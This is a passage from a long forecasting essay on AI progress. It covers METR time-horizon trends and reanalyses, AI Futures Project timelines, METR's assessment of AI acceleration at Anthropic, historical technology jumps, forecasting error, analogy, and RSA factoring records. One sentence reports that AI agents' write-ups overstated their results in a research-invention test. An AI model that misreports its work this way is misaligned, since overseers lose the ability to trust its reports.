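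*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. While that share is small, a developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than the whole budget. If the share starts at 1 per cent, it can grow a hundredfold at most, and after that the spending can grow only as fast as the budget. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast has another year to run.

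### Seven years so far

Scott Alexander uses the failed S-curve as the main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to flatten at the moment someone analyses it. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly made the same mistake for countries where birth rates were falling steadily. They projected that the rates would level off from the year of the forecast, but the rates kept falling.

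According to Astral Codex Ten, someone who claims that AI progress will stop before it reaches a worrying level therefore has two options. They can model what drives progress, such as data centre growth and algorithmic efficiency, and explain where existing models go wrong. Or they can admit that they don't understand the process, in which case they should use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb behind the earlier estimates of how long a new paradigm will take to arrive.

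The law's formula follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. A trend that has lasted a years ends within the next s years only if more than a/(a + s) of it is already over. The probability of that is

1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s)

Alexander dates the era of scaling up language models from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent, and there is an even chance that it lasts at least seven more. (Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because very long waits are not quite rare enough.)

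The result depends on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning takes off, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in horizons, 2024 | 2 to 3 | 40–50% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is an arbitrary starting date, and the essay's own rule supports a later one. Under that rule, the expected wait before a trend changes shape is the time since its last change. METR's trend changed around 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. A forecaster who extends the recent rate should therefore allow close to an even chance that it will change within two years. The change could also be another acceleration, since Lindy's law does not predict direction.

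The law also makes the doubtful assumption that forecasters come upon a trend at a random moment. They did not come upon the METR chart at random, because METR drew it in 2025, after several years of remarkable progress, and filled in the earlier points retrospectively. Even a long-running trend can end soon. Applied in 1961 to speed records since the first aeroplane, the formula gives a 12 per cent chance that they would stop rising by 1969, as the record for people did. That single case is weak evidence against the law, because an event with a 12 per cent chance should happen about one time in eight.

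Alexander offers the law only for people who know nothing about the process, but forecasters can find out how many data centres are under construction and whether developers can afford them. Alexander says that people who have studied this expect scaling to continue at the current rate for another few years. Their forecast is better evidence than the trend's age, but it concerns only an input, and growth in time horizons could slow even while computation keeps growing. The law is mainly useful for checking confident claims that the trend will end soon because it has already risen so far.

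### How reliable the horizons are

METR estimates the time horizons of the strongest models from very few long tasks. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the time for the rest. No task took longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

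With so few long tasks, results on easy ones can move the estimate in odd ways. In a research note for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than its real ones. An unexpected failure on an easy task makes the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on four public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of them.

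The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR believes. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, but Barry stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

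These errors do much less damage to the doubling time than to the horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor c, then on a logarithmic chart all the points are too high by the same distance, and the slope of the line is unchanged. The date at which the line reaches any given length moves by

delay = doubling time × log₂ c

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found about what this formula suggests. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move a forecast date by a little over four months. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

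An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than recorded, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. METR has data that could show whether this happened.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty does rise roughly that way for most task lengths, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to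 one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Their curve also predicted success better than METR's did on tasks not used to fit it, mostly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o.

This weakens some popular readings of the chart, since the climb from 4 minutes to 15 was a small gain in ability. But it barely changes the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score for each system that does not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost match the logarithms of METR's horizons, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. They warn that for tasks longer than any in the collection, difficulty might again rise more slowly with length, or might rise faster. A horizon could then grow much faster or stall with no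 change in how fast the models were improving.

### Extending the line from here

Horizons on METR's kind of task have kept growing through two years of new models, and the growth still appears with a larger collection of tasks, a corrected formula and several independent reanalyses. The doubling time since 2024 is less certain, between three and four and a half months depending on the tasks and the starting date. Any single horizon estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table shows how much each uncertainty affects a forecast that starts from 40 hours in September 2026, with a working month counted as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

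| Doubling time | Working month | Working year | Working year, if horizons are 2.3 times too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4.3 months | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | Late 2027 | Around the start of 2030 | Autumn 2030 |

As in Cotra's earlier forecast from biological anchors, how fast the time horizon grows matters more than how long it is now. METR predicted in its first time-horizon paper that within five years, by early 2030, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, as in the old trend, it would now reach one month about two years earlier than predicted.

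These dates apply only to well-defined tasks that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. For September 2026, Naam converts general benchmark scores into an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside the company. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. Starting from the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 in February and doubling it every 3.6 months gives about four and a half hours by September, which is still about 22 times OpenAI's estimate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR, by contrast, found similar exponential trends in other fields, though horizons there were sometimes far longer or shorter.

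The later dates in the table will be hard to check because such long horizons are hard to measure. To time one 2,000-hour task the way it timed its short ones, METR would have to pay several professionals to each spend a year on the same problem.

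## From longer software tasks to automated AI research

Many forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, since a system that improves its own successors could speed up progress in everything else. The simplest way to forecast this is to assume that time horizons will keep growing as they have, choose a task length at which research would be automated, and find the date when the trend line reaches it.

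In May 2026 METR's tasks could measure horizons reliably up to about 16 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings

That is 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, and 24 months if each takes 7, as in its first one. The two rates give May 2027 and May 2028. (The later date already looks about six months too late, because horizons reached 40 hours by September.)

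Nobody has shown that a month is the right length, though. A single experiment may take days, while a line of research can take years.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| One working year | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 31 months | 60 months |
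| Ten working years | 10.3 | 37 months | 72 months |

Because growth is exponential, making the required tasks ten times as long adds only a year at the faster rate. Choosing the wrong length is therefore a smaller risk than the possibility that no length would be enough.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the human times it uses measure how long tasks take people who are new to a project, not people who already know it. Second, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Third, most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring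 it automatically.

A forecaster can allow for the lack of background by requiring a longer horizon. If a newcomer takes five times as long as someone who knows the project, a month of work by the person who knows it corresponds to a five-month horizon, which moves the forecast about eight months later at the faster rate. Forecasters can't make a similar adjustment for work that a program can't score, because METR measures its horizon only on work that a program can score.

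### How AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model reach a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, along with a forecast of when AI would outdo the best human programmers. The group used two methods to make the forecast.

One method extended METR's trend to a chosen horizon at 80 per cent reliability, and allowed for doublings that keep getting faster. If the next doubling takes d months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, n doublings take

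10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 10d, however large n is. If d is four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. Stine's speed curve also reached infinity in a finite time, but an infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite speed, since it would only mean that the system succeeded often enough on tasks of every length.

The other method started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's collection of machine-learning engineering problems, and added an estimated number of months for each remaining gap:

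- longer tasks
- large and complicated bodies of code
- work for which nobody supplies a running score
- several projects that affect one another
- the specialised skills of leading AI companies
- lower cost and higher speed
- anything the forecasters had not thought of

This is a better way to handle the linking assumption than picking a horizon and assuming it is long enough, since people can check whether each gap has closed. But adding up the time needed for each gap is only right if the gaps close one after another. If developers work on all of them at once, the date depends on the gap that takes longest to close.

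In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent as more data came in.

The group's newer AI Futures Model takes a longer route from horizon to date:

1. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
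2. The model converts that horizon into effective compute.
3. It projects the growth of effective compute, which speeds up as AI does more of the research.
4. It then estimates how AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, improves until AI can replace the researchers too.

In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one.

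In a rough calculation, the forecast date depends more on whether doubling times shrink than on the length of task required. Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, which must double 10.7 times to reach a working year. If each doubling takes four months, that happens in September 2029. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it happens in May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median. The second date is sixteen months earlier, whereas cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by only about six months at the steady rate.

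By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in this method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the doublings should speed up. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they tracked how long uplift minus 1 takes to double.

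Uplift is closer to the goal than a horizon, but it is hard to measure. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The extra value grew from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. Another year at that rate would bring the factor to 4.3, but respondents forecast only 2.5 for March 2027.

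### The forecasts of November 2026

The group's latest forecasts concern a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would let a company do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, gave a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

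| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the speed-up METR estimated | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

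None of the simple extrapolations in the table uses METR's time horizon, and they are not independent of one another. The February date depends on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, and one of the late 2027 dates comes from a chart that Anthropic published. METR's estimate was also the biggest reason the group changed its mind.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Anthropic combines many test scores into one internal index. Its models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed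 that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, but stressed that this was uncertain.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has raised the speed of progress to 1.7 times what it used to be. That matches the arithmetic, since four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.1 at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.5 at the top. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

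The group calculates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Yet in July, measured progress was about three quarters as fast as in the scenario. If both findings are right, AI began to speed up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, so the link from coding skill to faster research was stronger than expected. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

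Outsiders can't easily tell which it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Ruling that out requires evidence from the unreleased models. METR also reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

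Most of the tests in Anthropic's index have clear aims and checkable results, so the index leaves out much the same work as METR's time horizon does. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in public models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Even so, METR's estimate is better evidence for the link than another point on the time-horizon chart would be, because it concerns what happened when a company used AI in its research. Attributing the faster progress to the AI is still only a guess.

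Several prominent people brought their forecasts forward after the report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Because they were responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Research in which AI already does well

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists software engineering, creating datasets and open-ended work to improve a defined metric among the parts of AI research that AI can already do. It describes carrying a research project through from start to finish as one obvious gap.

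METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment comparing how much successive models help people. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Anthropic released the two models four months apart, and on METR's trend, horizons would have slightly more than doubled in that time. The speed-up was therefore nearly proportional to the expected growth in horizons. But the experiment covered a single task with a single number to improve, and on such work one would expect time savings to grow with horizons.

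### Judgement, invention and everyday work

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also covered work that requires judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another exercise, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

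These results show that a model with a time horizon of a working week can still be poor at planning the sort of study METR does every month. However, they come from a single date and record only whether a design was useful. Designs could have improved from hopeless to nearly useful over the past year without changing the result, just as models improved for years while scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI.

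Owen and Bye report a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

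The agents did badly in this test even though they had a clear number to improve, so they struggle with more than work that is hard to score. The comparison is demanding, though, because researchers try many methods and mostly publish the ones that work. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched this published method either.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and no model met their standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

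The two strongest models in Hong's study, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch's combined benchmark index, but on the real tasks Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable. A forecaster who knew only the index would have expected similar scores. Performance on real work evidently depends on something the index doesn't measure, at least in comparisons between different companies' models.

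### From more code to more results

Estimates of how much AI helps tend to be smaller when they measure something closer to finished work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value.

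Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, though Anthropic cautions that line counts measure quantity, not quality. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

The simplest explanation for the shrinking is that a faster part speeds up the whole only in proportion to its share of the work. If AI makes a fraction f of a job s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

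overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s)

Doing half of a job eight times as fast makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did four fifths of AI research instantly and people did the last fifth at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. So if AI lacked a necessary ability, people could stay in charge of research for a long time even while AI made it several times faster.

### A missing ability or a delay

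These results fit two accounts of the link. On the first, research needs something that METR's horizon does not measure, such as deciding which questions matter, and horizons could grow for years without AI systems gaining it. This is Ord's omitted variable again, and a longer record of well-defined tasks would contain no information about it. Treating month-long software tasks as nearly automated research would then be the first-step fallacy.

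On the other account, AI is improving at messy work just as quickly but started from further behind. If the horizon on real work is shorter than METR's by a factor of g, and both double every D months, real work lags by

delay = D × log₂ g

OpenAI's internal data allow a rough estimate of g. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If success falls with task length about as it did for GPT-5, that implies a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The ratio is about 17, and at 3.6 months per doubling the delay is about 15 months. The delay would vary greatly between kinds of work, since the agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that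 runs finished models.

Naam infers that the gap is widening from the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October, which would be evidence against a simple delay. In Naam's comparisons of the same models, the extrapolated 80 per cent horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam considers the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose that nobody could finish 15 per cent of the tasks in a company's records as written. No agent could then succeed more than 85 per cent of the time. With GPT-5's slope, the measured 80 per cent horizon would be nearly six times too short, but the 50 per cent horizon would be only about a third too short. Impossible tasks could therefore explain less of the 17-fold gap at 50 per cent than of the larger gaps at 80 per cent. Four months is also a short period for judging a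 trend.

The best evidence for a delay is that a similar gap has closed before. By early 2025, horizons had been doubling for six years, but AI tools still slowed down experienced open-source developers in a randomised trial by METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up, within about a year, in which newer models sped developers up. The true gain was probably larger than measured, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help a lot.

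Hong's result suggests that models lack an ability, though Anthropic's models may already be acquiring it. A delay seems more likely than a missing ability for the engineering side of research, where newer models already save people time. Nobody has published a long enough record of models deciding what to study to show a trend.

The two accounts make different predictions for the end of 2027, if METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months:

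| Measure | If real work lags on the same curve | If an ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 per cent horizon | About 700 hours | About 700 hours |
| 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own research | About 40 hours | Still a few hours |
| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | At least some | Few or none |
| Effect of AI on the pace of progress | Still rising | Levelling off as human judgement becomes the bottleneck |

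Neither column contains a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even if the gap is only a delay, agents that finish half of 40-hour research tasks could not replace a company's researchers. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 therefore depends on progress speeding up well beyond the current trend. The main evidence that it will is METR's estimate for Anthropic.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by a slightly later date, March 2028. If the length of the tasks its agents can complete keeps doubling at the current rate, they would be able to do OpenAI research tasks that take a person a working month about five months after that. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People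 still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

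## How to test a trend or an analogy before relying on it

For a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, progress would have to move well ahead of its current trend. Technologies have sometimes jumped ahead of their trends. To find out how often, AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes, explosives, cotton gins and chess programs.

### How often technologies jump

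As with the altitude records, the survey measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. It calls a jump "robust" if it clearly breaks from the trend and "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress.

| Type of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

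Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the atomic bomb and the Paris gun.

AI Impacts treats the 32 per cent figure as at best an upper limit for trends in general, because its researchers were looking for jumps. According to its account of the method, they began with about ninety suggestions, which came from friends, readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. Even in this sample, only 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust jumps. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 per cent in any decade. That estimate is rough because some trends go back thousands of years with very little data.

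Some jumps look sudden only because of what people chose to measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross 1,600 miles of water. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained range and speed. When two British airmen made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

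A forecaster could have foreseen the jump in speed when aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic by plotting the range of aeroplanes as well as the speed of earlier crossings. The crossing speeds alone would have given no warning. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and any unpowered missile that can reach another continent has to travel much faster than an aeroplane.

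A jump is also a reason to doubt that the old rate of progress will return. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect further fast progress.

### How fast forecasting errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond studied how far ordinary trend forecasts tend to miss. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

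In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years into the future. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

- Each of the next τ years brings a new shock with variance K². The shocks accumulate, which gives a variance of K² × τ.
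- The estimated rate is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the rate by τ years multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K² × τ²/m.

Adding the two gives

error variance ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

with a further correction when m is very small. If the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, the two sources of error are equally large. If it reaches four times as far, uncertainty about the rate contributes four fifths of the variance.

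In 2013, for example, a solar module cost 82 cents per watt. Over the previous 33 years, the natural logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with K equal to 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected fall in the logarithm is 17 × 0.10, or 1.7, which gives a price of about 15 cents. The bracket in the formula is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8, or 0.76. The price would fail to fall only if the forecast missed by at least 1.7/0.76, or 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of a little over 1 per cent.

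That is too confident. Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years as if from various past dates. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation for solar modules to 1.03 and the chance of no fall to about 5 per cent. The range within two standard deviations of the forecast is then about 2 cents to $1.18.

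The method's error bars are reliable but wide. Its results also benefited from hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at the whole record. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Because their sample leans toward steady improvement and the AI Impacts sample leans toward jumps, a trend chosen without looking at its shape would probably be harder to forecast than those 53 costs and jump less often than the trends in the AI Impacts survey.

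Neither study tests a linking assumption. Farmer and Lafond could estimate how likely solar modules were to reach 15 cents, but not what people would do with them at that price.

### What makes an analogy strong

Forecasters often borrow the link from another field, and better error bars don't help them decide whether to trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) compares several theories of when such arguments work. One of its examples is the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 that other planets might be inhabited. In the style of the philosopher Mary Hesse, it can go in two columns:

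| Earth | Mars |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Supports life | May support life |

For an argument by analogy, Hesse required the known similarities between the two cases to be causally related to the inferred one. Mars's moons, for example, are a reason to expect life there only if Earth's moon has something to do with life here. She also required that the second case not be known to lack any essential property of the first. Physicists used to reason about heat as if it were a fluid, but they later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

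According to the encyclopedia entry, both conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. Nobody knew of a cause connecting those twelve properties to attraction to metal points, but it was a good guess and worth testing.

The philosopher Paul Bartha loosened the conditions in 2010. He requires a clear connection in the first case between the known similarities and the inferred feature. This connection may be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. The two cases must also have no critical differences, and which differences are critical depends on the connection.

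Counting similarities doesn't show how strongly an analogy supports a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is icy and resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy gives more support to life on ancient Mars than to life there today.

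Bartha's conditions still leave much to judgement. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that words such as "relevant" and "critical" remain ambiguous, and that he doesn't show how to combine his criteria into a precise conclusion. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule for analogies exists, and thinks that whether each one holds depends on facts about the case. The conditions are good for identifying what an analogy's supporters and critics should be arguing about, but I would not use them to score it.

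AI research may well reveal its difficulties one at a time, as driving did, which would support the argument from driverless cars to AGI. But engineers had to deal with nearly all the hazards of the road before a car could carry passengers unattended, because a mistake can kill. In research, a person or a program can often check a result before anyone relies on it, so a system that fails half the time can still be useful. This difference is critical for forecasting when AI will speed up research, but it matters much less for forecasting when AI can do research with no people involved, since nobody would be left to check the results.

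### Seven questions

These questions apply to trends and analogies alike.

1. Can the goal be stated as a value of the metric? If not, the forecast needs an argument as well as a curve.
2. What mechanism links them? The best answers also say how much of the metric is enough, as aerodynamics does for engine power.
3. Does the present method have a known ceiling? Knowledge of the method may reveal one, as with balloons. If there is a ceiling, the forecast depends on the next method, which may already be improving quickly without holding any records, like aeroplanes before 1919.
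4. What else does the goal require? Whichever requirement takes longest to meet sets the date, as control did for the aeroplane.
5. Does the metric still discriminate at the values concerned? Scores near zero or full marks can hide large differences in ability, as on ARC-AGI-2.
6. How long is the record relative to the forecast? With seven years of data, the bracket in Farmer and Lafond's formula is 2 + 0.6 for a forecast two years ahead, so the short record does little harm. For fourteen years ahead it is 14 + 28, and most of the error comes from not knowing the rate.
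7. Would another baseline or analogy reverse the answer? If so, as with the speed records of 1953, the date comes mostly from the forecaster's choice.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, von Foerster's population forecast was based on a long record of growth, but it failed once the cause of that growth changed.

### Factoring RSA numbers

RSA is a widely used method of encryption. Each public key contains a large number N, the product of two primes that the owner keeps secret. Anyone who can factor N, which means finding the two primes, can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Longer numbers are harder to factor, and cryptographers measure their length in bits.

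In February 2020, six researchers set a factoring record with RSA-250, an 829-bit number (*Integer Factoring Records*). The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

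Suppose the goal is for someone to publicly factor a 1024-bit RSA number, and the metric is the length of the longest RSA number publicly factored so far. The goal is a point on that metric, so the forecast doesn't need an assumption linking the two. The metric can also still register further progress, since a number is either factored or not and longer numbers are always available.

The mechanism is unusually well understood. All these records used the number field sieve, an algorithm from 1990. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, gives its cost, which for large N is roughly proportional to

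exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This leaves out a correction that shrinks as N grows, so it is safer for comparing numbers of similar length than for calculating the amount of computation needed from scratch.

| Length of N | Work, relative to 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 |
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1024 bits | 30 |
| 2048 bits | 35 billion |

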